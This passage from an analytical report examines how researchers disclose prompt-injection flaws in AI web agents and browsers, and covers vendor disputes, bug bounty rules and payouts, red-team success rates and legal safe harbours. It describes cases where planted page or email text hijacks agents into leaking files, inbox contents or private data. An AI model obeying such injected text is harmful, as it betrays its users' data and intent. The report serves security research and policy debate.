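Researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor, and users can usually install a fix by the time attackers read about the flaw. Zenity followed this custom with the Comet file theft, extending the deadline from 90 to 120 days when it found the first bypass. It published on 3 March 2026, 18 days after confirming the second patch.

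A deadline has less effect when the vendor has no patch to release. Zenity published the Atlas findings almost seven months after reporting them, while the weakness was still unfixed. LayerX published BioShocking about eight months after its first report and said five of the six products were still vulnerable. Waiting longer might not have led to fixes, and users would have kept trusting their agents with accounts that a web page could reach. But criminals can also learn from publication which products to attack and roughly how.

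Trail of Bits withheld the names of the affected products but published examples of the text it had used in its attacks. It argued that the flaws affect agentic browsers broadly, so naming some products might have given users of others false confidence. But without the names, users cannot tell which products to avoid, while attackers can try the published examples on all of them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner did nearly the opposite. They named every product, described what each allowed, and wrote a guide for ordinary users, but released only simple test pages and no sophisticated injection. This approach is more useful to users and less so to criminals. But their caution also left them without the complete attack that OpenAI wanted to see, which made their report easier to decline.

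### The vendors' objections

Vendors complain that some reports are hard to use. Perplexity said that SquareX had sent only a link to an online document, with no context, which it could not open. It asked for access and got no reply, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. SquareX replied that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack and that Perplexity had since blocked it in a "silent update". Both accounts could be true, since Perplexity may have learned about the flaw from the press and then fixed it.

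Perplexity also disputed that SquareX had shown any real danger. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the scenario was "contrived" because someone would have to persuade the user to load malware by hand. This objection is serious because a person who installs malicious software is at risk in any browser, so the attack matters only if Comet made the consequences worse. SquareX meant its ransomware demonstration to show that it did. Perplexity called the work "fake security research" but added protections as a precaution.

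Vendors also have limited time for triage. To check a report like Zenity's, an employee has to set up an email account, a calendar and perhaps a messaging service, run the attack several times, and then judge whether the agent went beyond what the user asked. It is easy to put aside a long report that gives no success rate, or one that describes only what an attacker could do after some other defence fails. This makes OpenAI's request for an end-to-end attack more understandable, although the request shifts the work to unpaid researchers.

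Vendors' most general objection is that the agent did what it was designed to do. When Zenity presented the PleaseFix attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, some vendors had issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. A vendor cannot simply remove an agent's ability to read email or act on other sites, because the agent would then be of little use, but this is a weak reason for closing a report. A user who asks for a summary of an inbox intends the agent to read the messages, not to share the contents of their Google Drive with a stranger.

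Vendors' explanations are also missing from much of the public record. LayerX is the only source for the vendors' replies to BioShocking. Mascellino (2026) contacted the vendors separately for *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* but had no answers from them to include. LayerX may be right that Anthropic's patch failed, but it did not explain what the patch changed or how it tested the result.

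### What the reporters sell

Most of the companies behind these reports benefit when people worry about web agents. According to TechIntelPro, LayerX sells protection for Comet, the browser in which it reported both weaknesses. LayerX has also announced its acquisition by Akamai, a large internet security company. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the same week it presented its attacks at Black Hat, and its web page about the attacks ends by offering a product demonstration.

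Brave had a different interest because it was building an agent for its own browser. It found the flaw in Comet while comparing that agent with existing ones. Trail of Bits sells security audits, and Perplexity had been one of its clients. The University of Washington researchers had no product to sell, though gifts from Microsoft partly funded their study.

These interests affect the presentation of findings more clearly than the facts. Companies give their findings memorable names and describe them in dramatic terms. Zenity calls its attacks "zero-click", for example, but they begin only after the user asks the agent to do something, such as accept a meeting. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told CTech that the problem "is not a bug we can patch away". That is also a good sales argument for Zenity, whose software monitors agents from outside, but the vendors' own statements support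 it. Perplexity's security team called prompt injection unsolved in October 2025, as PPC Land reported, and OpenAI has said much the same.

A reporter's commercial interest is less of a concern when the vendor confirms the finding. Perplexity reproduced Zenity's file theft and rated it critical, so readers do not have to rely on Zenity's word. Results that do not help the reporter are also more credible. Cato CTRL wrote that Claude for Chrome and Atlas resisted HashJack, although a longer list of vulnerable products would have drawn more attention. Claims that neither the vendor nor another researcher has confirmed, such as LayerX's about Anthropic's patch, deserve more caution.

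Without these companies, there would be far fewer reports. Zenity's work on Comet alone took almost four months from first report to confirmed fix and included two meetings with Perplexity and repeated tests. Few unpaid researchers could spend that much time on one product, much less five.

### Changes to products

Some reports led vendors to change their products. Perplexity removed the ordinary way for Comet's agent to open local files. Microsoft and Perplexity stopped their agents from following instructions hidden in web addresses. OpenAI changed Atlas in response to BioShocking, and LayerX accepted the fix as effective.

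Chaikin and Sahib of Brave recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, require the user's approval for sensitive steps, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Brave later built the action check and the separation from ordinary browsing into its own agent.

Vendors made the clearest changes where they could remove an ability that few users would miss, such as opening files on the user's computer while accepting a meeting, or obeying text in a web address. Reading email and acting in several accounts are the main reasons to use an agent, and vendors mostly responded to reports about those abilities with acknowledgements or labels such as "informative".

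A vendor can also make a report obsolete without answering it. OpenAI shut down its Atlas browser in August 2026, the same month Zenity published its attacks on it. To find out whether the products that replaced Atlas share the weakness, researchers have to test each one and start again with a new report.

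## What bug bounty programmes pay for and leave out

A bug bounty's published rules influence which flaws researchers look for, because people who test products for a living have little reason to look for flaws that no programme pays for.

### From submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can make an agent forward its user's email to a stranger. The researcher first checks the programme's scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify. If the flaw qualifies, the researcher reports it with the steps to reproduce it, often through Bugcrowd, HackerOne or another company that runs programmes for many vendors.

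During triage, someone tries to reproduce the failure and checks whether the vendor already knew about it. If the report is valid, the vendor rates the flaw's severity, which largely determines the payment. Google bases the rating on what an attacker could do and how important the product is. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as AI Studio. A panel decides the final amount.

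If the vendor decides that a fix is needed, engineers then work on one. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reported in December 2024 that about one in six of more than 140 reports on its generative AI products had led a product team to act, a rate similar to that across Google's other programmes.

The table compares three standing programmes that cover web agents with a one-week event that tested models on related tasks.

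| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Evidence required | Top reward | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents that do harm or leak data | General jailbreaks | The attack works at least half the time | $7,500 | Six rewards at one count |
| Google's AI programme | Unauthorised changes to accounts, leaks of private data | Jailbreaks, and injections that only affect what the model writes | The reporter has verified a clear threat | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | About $890,000 for AI reports |
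| Google's Chrome programme, rules for agents | Injections that breach a security boundary | Injections that breach none | A demonstration of the breach | $20,000 | $3.7 million in 2025 for the whole browser |
| Anthropic and Gray Swan's live bug bounty | Successful injections in 11 test scenarios | Browser tasks | Success against a model whose name is hidden | A share of a prize pool | Attack success rates by model |

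Other vendors take reports on their agents. Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, including those no bounty had covered, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. That should include Copilot in Edge. Perplexity receives reports through Bugcrowd, which handled Zenity's report on Comet.

### What OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's first bounty programme, in 2023, offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but did not cover the behaviour of its models. The company asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form because investigating them takes a lot of specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A hijacked agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model misbehaves but the user can lose data as in an ordinary break-in.

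OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for harmful failures that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Its team and the team behind OpenAI's security bug bounty can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who submits to the wrong programme should not lose a valid finding.

The category that matters most for web agents is third-party prompt injection. To qualify, an attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The category covers OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT agent and similar products, so it should also cover the products that replaced Atlas. OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.

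General jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, are out of scope, so OpenAI will not pay someone for getting ChatGPT to be rude or to reveal information that a search engine would easily find. It runs private campaigns for more dangerous cases. Its *Bio bug bounty*, which opened in July 2025, offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported a maximum of $7,500 for a hijacked agent, less than a third of that amount. The difference is reasonable if OpenAI thinks such a jailbreak could contribute to mass casualties.

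ITPro also reports that researchers may attack only test accounts they own, and that each flaw must have clear steps to fix it. OpenAI says it cannot reward "requests for general product improvements".

The last condition suits prompt injection poorly, because the most useful fix may be a model that is harder to mislead, which sounds like a general improvement. The condition favours flaws that ordinary programming can fix, such as Comet's access to local files.

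### How Google separates injections from their effects

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's dedicated AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025. Accounts seem to conflict on whether the programme covers prompt injections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says they are out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists them among the vulnerabilities covered.

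The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for what an injection does to the victim rather than for the injection itself. The most serious category, S1, covers attacks that change the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Another category covers leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval. Google excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems (a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend) and injections that only affect content, because it does not consider a bounty the right way to handle them. It asks people to report them through each product's feedback function.

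Under these rules, a researcher who shows that hidden text on a page can make Gemini write a silly summary earns nothing, but one who shows that it can make Gemini delete the user's files could earn the top reward. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, made a similar distinction. They covered injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account, but excluded anything users did to the model in their own sessions.

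Some harmful cases fall between the two. A page that gets an agent to repeat a false phone number for the user's bank has changed only what the model writes, yet the user could lose money by calling that number. Google pays for some attacks that help phishing, but according to SecurityWeek, that category covers only attacks that insert lasting code into a Google-branded site where other users will see it, so a false number in a summary probably wouldn't qualify.

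Separate rules cover Google's agent in Chrome. Parker announced rewards of up to $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries Google built around it. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), an injection qualifies if it makes the agent act without confirmation, takes sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, or gets past a safeguard that should have stopped it.

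It is easier to apply these rules than to judge whether a model behaved well. If Chrome's design doesn't allow the agent to type on a site and an injection makes it type there, the researcher has clearly found a breach. But the counterfeit bow tie attack would probably earn no reward, because the agent stays on the shop's site and the user approves the payment. Vendors that rely more on the user's approval will reward fewer attacks of this kind.

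### Anthropic's one-week event

Anthropic used the term "live bug bounty" for an event closer to the public contests described earlier. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a week in which expert red-teamers competed for a pool of prizes by attacking models from several companies. Gray Swan hosted the event, and Anthropic had first used the format for Opus 4.8.

The participants did not know which model they were attacking. They worked on 11 new scenarios, of which four involved coding, four involved software tools, and three involved computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario against each model. Anthropic turned off the extra protections in its products, while other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may have included safeguards.

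| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |
| Weakest model in the event | 14.29% |

Sonnet 5's rates were 0.35% for tool use, 0.1% for coding and 0.07% for computer use. The largest improvement over Sonnet 4.6 was in coding, where the rate fell from 3.3%. Opus 4.8 resisted every attack in the tool-use scenarios but did worse than Sonnet 5 in coding, at 0.41%.

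A rate of 0.19% is about one success in 526 attempts. It measures how much searching the attackers did for each success, not how often a finished attack works. Suppose a red-teamer fails 99 times and then finds text that would hijack the model in eight runs out of ten. The event's success rate would be 1%, or one in 100 attempts, because the red-teamer cannot submit the same success again. OpenAI's 50% rule would apply to the finished text, which succeeds 80% of the time.

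The distinction helps explain a large gap in Anthropic's figures. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.19% of attempts in the live bounty but 31.5% in the company's browser test, both without product safeguards. For the browser test, Anthropic selected high-quality attacks and made sure that the agent saw them. The live bounty counted every attack people tried and included no browser scenarios, so its results are weak evidence of how often a well-prepared page would hijack Claude in Chrome.

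Anthropic also runs a regular security bounty and pays for jailbreaks. The maximum payment is $35,000 for new techniques that extract harmful biological information, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Why require an attack to work half the time

OpenAI's 50% rule doesn't account for how many agents encounter an attack. If 1,000 agents read a page whose injection works 20% of the time, about 200 of them will follow the attacker. That injection falls short of the rule, while an attack that works 50% of the time but reaches only 100 agents meets it and would hijack about 50.

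The rule does make reports easier to check. A triager who runs a reported attack and sees it fail cannot tell whether the attack is unreliable or the report is false. If the attack works with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An attack that works half the time needs 5 runs, one that works 20% of the time needs 14, and one that works 1% of the time needs 299.

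Most of this effort would go into false reports, because a triager can stop as soon as an attack succeeds but has to finish all the runs before dismissing a report. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 reports, of which 950 are false. Dismissing those takes 4,750 runs if the vendor looks only for attacks that work at least half the time, and 13,300 if it also wants to catch attacks that work 20% of the time.

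Confirming that an attack meets the threshold is harder than seeing it succeed once. A triager who makes ten runs and requires at least five successes will reject an attack with a true success rate of 60% about 17% of the time, and will accept one with a true rate of 20% about 3% of the time.

OpenAI may apply the threshold less strictly than the announcement suggests. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the programme's own page accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A log of 20 successes in 100 runs would be strong evidence, but the researcher has to do those runs without knowing whether OpenAI will consider the impact high enough.

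The essay calls the 50% requirement far too demanding and suggests a much lower threshold, or perhaps a single success. The vendor may learn something from one success, but paying for any single success would encourage people to submit whatever worked once in hundreds of automated attempts, and triagers would struggle to reproduce most of it.

Google's older abuse rules offer a better compromise. Google based rewards on an attack's probability and impact, and paid up to $13,337 if both were high, $3,133.70 to $5,000 if the impact was high and the probability medium, and $1,337 if the impact was high and the probability low. It judged probability by the attack's prerequisites and the chance that the victim would notice, and did not measure how often an attack succeeded against a model. A programme for agents could add measured success rates to a similar scale. An attack on email that succeeded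 20% of the time would then still earn a reward, but a smaller one than an attack that succeeded 80% of the time.

The threshold also means that a researcher who finds an injection that succeeds 20% of the time has to improve it before OpenAI's standard terms clearly cover it. The weakness was already visible at 20%, so the extra work mostly produces a more dangerous attack.

### Rewards and what an attack is worth

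A criminal could earn more from the 20% attack than from a bounty. If the attack hijacked 200 agents, stealing $37.50 from each victim would match OpenAI's maximum of $7,500, and stealing $100 from each would match Google's $20,000.

Typical payments are much lower than the maximum. DIGIT reported that OpenAI's new programme made two awards in its first few days, averaging $500. By the time the Effective Altruism Forum essay appeared, it had made six, and the average for the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount the programme pays. A criminal could get the same $250 by taking $1.25 from each of 200 victims.

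Bounties can pay less than crime and still attract researchers, because theft carries the risk of prison and many researchers would never sell an attack at any price. Bounties also have to compete with other legal work, though, and those for web agents are low by comparison. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full-chain exploit of Chrome, an attack that starts from a web page and breaks out of the browser's protections, SecurityWeek reported. That is more than 12 times the maximum for hijacking Chrome's agent. Part of the gap is justified, because such exploits are much harder to build than a page that misleads an agent. But an attacker who takes over an agent in a logged-in browser may be able to read the victim's email or spend their money without controlling the computer itself.

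OpenAI has a similar gap between its own programmes. *Security on the path to AGI* announced a large increase in the maximum payment for OpenAI's security bounty. ITPro described the increase as fivefold, which would raise the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. Payments at the maximum are rare, though, and the programme paid an average of about $591 over the three months before DIGIT's article.

Higher payments can bring in more valuable reports. Google had paid just over $50,000 for its first 140 or so reports on generative AI, or about $360 per report. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 each. Google chose the participants and gave them a reason to concentrate on AI products, so the money alone may not explain the difference. By October, Google's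 total for AI products was just over $430,000, which suggests that most of it was paid at the Tokyo event.

Google's payments for AI reports continued to grow in 2025, though published accounts of the amount differ. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* says the AI programme paid over $890,000. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* says the new programme paid $350,000 and that $890,000 is the total for AI reports. Either figure is a small share of the $17.1 million Google paid overall, of which Chrome alone received $3.7 million. Neither figure separates web agents from other AI products.

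### Secrecy and duplicate reports

Some programmes require researchers to keep their work confidential. OpenAI's biology bounty places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's jailbreak bounty also requires one. Secrecy is sensible for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. It would do more harm in a programme for web agents, because an injection that works on one vendor's product often works on others, whose users also need protection.

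Researchers can learn little from past decisions even where no such agreement applies. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for not disclosing which reports it accepted or rejected, or why. It suggests that vendors publish real examples of both, without the details that criminals could use. A researcher could then tell whether an attack that requires two clicks, or one that leaks only part of a message, is worth pursuing. OpenAI also makes the final decision on every reward, so even a report that meets the published rules may earn less than its author expects.

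Vendors generally pay only once for a flaw. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* refer to the first actionable report. Google's older abuse rules paid nothing for issues the company already knew about and allowed one reward for several closely related reports. Without such limits, people could collect repeated payments by resubmitting the same flaw with small changes.

Duplicates are harder to recognise when the flaw is an injection. Two messages may share no wording but both work because the agent trusts text that resembles a request from its user, so a vendor could count them as one flaw or two. A vendor that defines a flaw broadly could reject almost any injection as a known issue, since every major vendor already knows that its agents can follow instructions in web pages, while one that defines it narrowly may pay repeatedly for rewordings of the same attack. A workable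 rule could be to count two reports as duplicates only if the same change stops both.

Limits on duplicates also discourage researchers from taking the time to meet the 50% rule. A researcher who spends three weeks making an attack reliable may lose the reward to someone who reports it first, but submitting it immediately may mean falling short of the threshold.

### More reports than people can check

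Programmes for ordinary software are already struggling with the number of reports they receive. AI tools can search code and write convincing reports in minutes, but the reports often describe flaws that do not exist. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* found that some companies had suspended their programmes because of such reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying for reports and said it had received many invalid ones written by AI, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

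Google's open-source bug bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme had covered widely used projects such as the Go programming language and had paid more than $327,000 in 2025. Google has promised an update in early 2027. In the meantime, it directs researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

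Valid reports can also arrive faster than recipients can handle them. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme for open-source software, after AI sped up reporting so much that recipients could neither check nor fix everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had left the programme in January because of the number of reports.

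More triage would help with false reports but not with a shortage of engineers to fix real flaws. Paying for a report of a flaw that nobody has time to fix can increase the danger, since the researcher and anyone who sees the report now know about it. Google's programme that pays for security improvements makes more sense when engineers are short, because some of the money goes towards repairs.

None of these suspensions concerned a web agent programme, but agents take more work to test than code. A researcher who reports a memory bug in Chrome can supply a small file that crashes the browser, and a triager can run it automatically. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reported that Google now wants concise reports that contain little more than such a proof. For an agent, the equivalent would be a test page, a test account and a log of every run. A vendor could then repeat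 the attack automatically, count the successes and have a person read only the reports that pass. A threshold below 50% would also become more practical, because 14 automated runs take little more of an employee's time than five.

Flaws in AI agents are harder to fix, because making a model less easily misled may have to wait for the next round of training. A hundred valid prompt injection reports might therefore lead to one improvement in training, or to none that the researchers who sent them can detect.

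### Evidence that a programme prevents harm

Payout totals and counts of rewards measure how active a programme is. To show that a report prevented harm, a vendor would have to estimate what would have happened without it. A simple estimate is

$$\text{hijacks prevented} \approx c \times M \times (p_0 - p_1).$$

Here $c$ is the chance that criminals would have used the weakness before the vendor found and fixed it without the report, and $M$ is the number of agents that would have encountered the attack in that time. The attack succeeds with probability $p_0$ before the fix and $p_1$ after it. Suppose the attack with a 20% success rate would have reached 1,000 agents, a fix lowers that rate to 5%, and there was a 10% chance that criminals would have used the attack. The report then prevented about 15 hijacks on average. If the fix stops only the reported wording and criminals would have used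 a different one, the report prevented none.

A vendor could measure $p_0$ and $p_1$ by testing the agent before and after the fix, using new attacks on the same weakness from people who had not seen the original report. Session records could show whether anyone had used the weakness before the report arrived, which would help estimate $c$ and $M$. Duplicate reports, which earn researchers nothing, would also help, because if three people independently report the same weakness within a month, a criminal could probably have found it as well. Vendors could publish all these figures, along with the time from report to fix, without revealing how any attack worked.

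They would also need to report how hard people had looked. Anthropic did this for a jailbreak bounty on its Fable 5 model. According to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks, both limited to simpler tasks. With those figures, a reader can tell that the small number of successes was not due to a lack of trying.

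OpenAI's six rewards are much harder to interpret without that information. The Effective Altruism Forum essay offers three explanations: the products may already be robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may reject reports to save money. Its author considers robustness the most likely. But the SOPBench results make that difficult to accept, at least for Atlas, which leaked private data in about two-thirds of its runs. Attacks that reliable would meet the 50% rule. Researchers may have sent OpenAI few such attacks, or OpenAI may have judged them duplicates or ineligible. A count of the reports OpenAI received, with the reason for each rejection, would narrow the possibilities.

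## Legal protection for researchers and shared records of flaws

A researcher whose report is rejected loses time and perhaps a reward, but one who tests without clear permission can face worse consequences. The vendor can close the researcher's account, and the vendor, a prosecutor or the owner of a website the agent visited can take the researcher to court.

### What a researcher risks

A vendor can ban an account without going to court. Its terms of service may forbid bypassing safeguards, even though security tests often require it, and abuse-detection software may not distinguish testers from criminals. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a study of a commercial web agent, because the model usually runs on the vendor's servers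 and cannot be used without an account.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main anti-hacking law in the United States, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. It permits both criminal charges and private lawsuits. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how courts have narrowed it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people break this law if they enter off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files, but not if they use permitted access for an improper purpose. A researcher is therefore much safer legally when their agent reads their own inbox than when it opens a stranger's.

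Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains that the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Office refused one for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

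Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that a US government telecommunications agency disagreed and supported an exemption similar to an existing one for security research. Perlmutter's reasoning fits web agents fairly well. If a vendor bans a researcher, an exemption will not restore the account. An exemption would matter more to someone who has to break a software lock on a desktop app to study how the app works.

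### Websites that a test touches

Testing a web agent can involve several companies, whereas testing a chatbot may involve only one. Zenity's attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, for instance, used WhatsApp and Amazon. Each website has its own terms and servers, and its owner may not have agreed to the test.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how unsettled the law is. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to make Comet identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary order against Perplexity in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August 2026, holding that the user "accesses" Amazon under the CFAA and that Comet's assistant is only the user's tool.

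The ruling helps vendors, but a researcher running a security test is a user. Researchers can take some comfort from the court's reluctance to criminalize ordinary users of AI browsers, though the court also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked in the comments whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

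An earlier case suggests that such claims can succeed. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ Labs did not break the CFAA by collecting public data from LinkedIn, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

The Amazon ruling also depends on Comet's design, in which the user's own browser contacted Amazon. With a cloud browser, the vendor's machines contact the website, so a court might decide that the vendor is accessing it. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

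Vendors leave much of this risk with the researcher. OpenAI's safety bounty requires tests that involve MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other services, to comply with the terms of any third party. If a service forbids automated access, testing an agent there may disqualify a researcher from a reward.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by owning everything the attack touches. An attack that steals data needs a page to carry the injection, an account or page with something to steal, and a place to send the stolen data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did this with their pages about the fictional Alice. Such a test attacks no outside website and puts no real person's data at risk, so the vendor is the main party with grounds to object.

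Some failures appear only on a real service. For example, researchers could not have used a mock shop to discover that Amazon's shopping assistant would complete an order for Atlas. Here a researcher can open separate accounts for the attacker and the victim and put only invented data in them. The planted text should also go where only the test agent will read it, because strangers' agents could open a public comment. Test accounts protect other users, but a fake profile may itself breach the website's terms, as the LinkedIn case shows, so the safest course is to ask the website's owner for permission.

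### Protections and their gaps

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make that kind of device or service safer.

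The policy does not stop a company from suing, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. It also may not cover all AI research, a concern that Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, raised in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. If a vendor denies that a reported behavior is a security flaw, as several have with web agents, the researcher is less certain that testing for it counts as security research.

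*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills. A Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. Developers trying to prevent such attacks might also restrict researchers who use a model in their tests.

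Vendors make some promises of their own. OpenAI says it values the input of hackers acting in good faith. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. The policy also limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability and bars them from stealing or deleting data, according to CyberScoop.

Those limits suit ordinary software better than agents, because showing how often an injection works can take dozens of runs. OpenAI also expected a complete attack from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, so a researcher has to demonstrate enough to convince one vendor without exceeding what another allows. Stealing invented data from a test account may meet both requirements, but the policies would be clearer if they said so.

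HackerOne (2026) tried to standardise these promises in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The guidance covers testing for safety bypasses and unintended outputs, so researchers do not first have to show that a failure is a conventional security flaw. HackerOne also says that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith or withdraw protection afterwards.

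Companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne switches on its older equivalent for conventional security research by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not widen a programme's scope. It covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a vendor cannot authorise a test on Amazon's website. Companies that adopt it promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research, but it is unclear from the announcement whether that includes paying for a lawyer.

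### The case for broader protection

Longpre and colleagues proposed wider commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI developers for a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one to protect it from account suspensions. A promise not to sue is of limited use to a researcher who has lost access to the product. They also suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help select researchers, and that banned researchers should have a fair way to appeal, so that the company under test would not make every decision.

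Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, extends the idea to reporting AI flaws. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system that passes reports to every company affected. With such a system, LayerX would not have had to report BioShocking separately to six vendors.

The main objection to broad protection is that criminals could abuse it. Someone caught attacking an agent could claim to be doing research, and a vendor that promised never to suspend researchers might hesitate to stop a real attack.

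The British government shares this worry. The UK's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and security companies have campaigned for years to change it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced plans for a "statutory defence" for researchers, Computer Weekly reported. Details that emerged in May 2026 showed that the proposed defence was much narrower than campaigners had hoped. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce.

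A defence like that would give almost no protection to research on web agents. Planting an injection on a page to see whether an agent follows it is not scanning, and a researcher who stopped at the first success could not say how reliable the attack was. The proposal also required people to carry out tests personally and did not address tests run by AI tools. The Home Office said it was still refining the plan. On 3 December 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) described the National Security Bill, which the government expects to contain the reform, as still forthcoming.

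Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. The lack of such reports suggests, though not strongly, that the British proposal is narrower than it needs to be.

The objection is also weaker for web agents than for some other AI research. Hijacking an agent in a test account harms nobody, whereas getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon gives a person dangerous information whatever their motive. A safe harbour could require researchers to use their own accounts and pages where possible, avoid other people's data, and report what they find. Someone who stole from strangers would fail these conditions even if they claimed to be doing research. The vendor would still have trouble recognising honest tests in progress, so it might suspend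 an account first and restore it after a quick review.

### From a private report to a shared record

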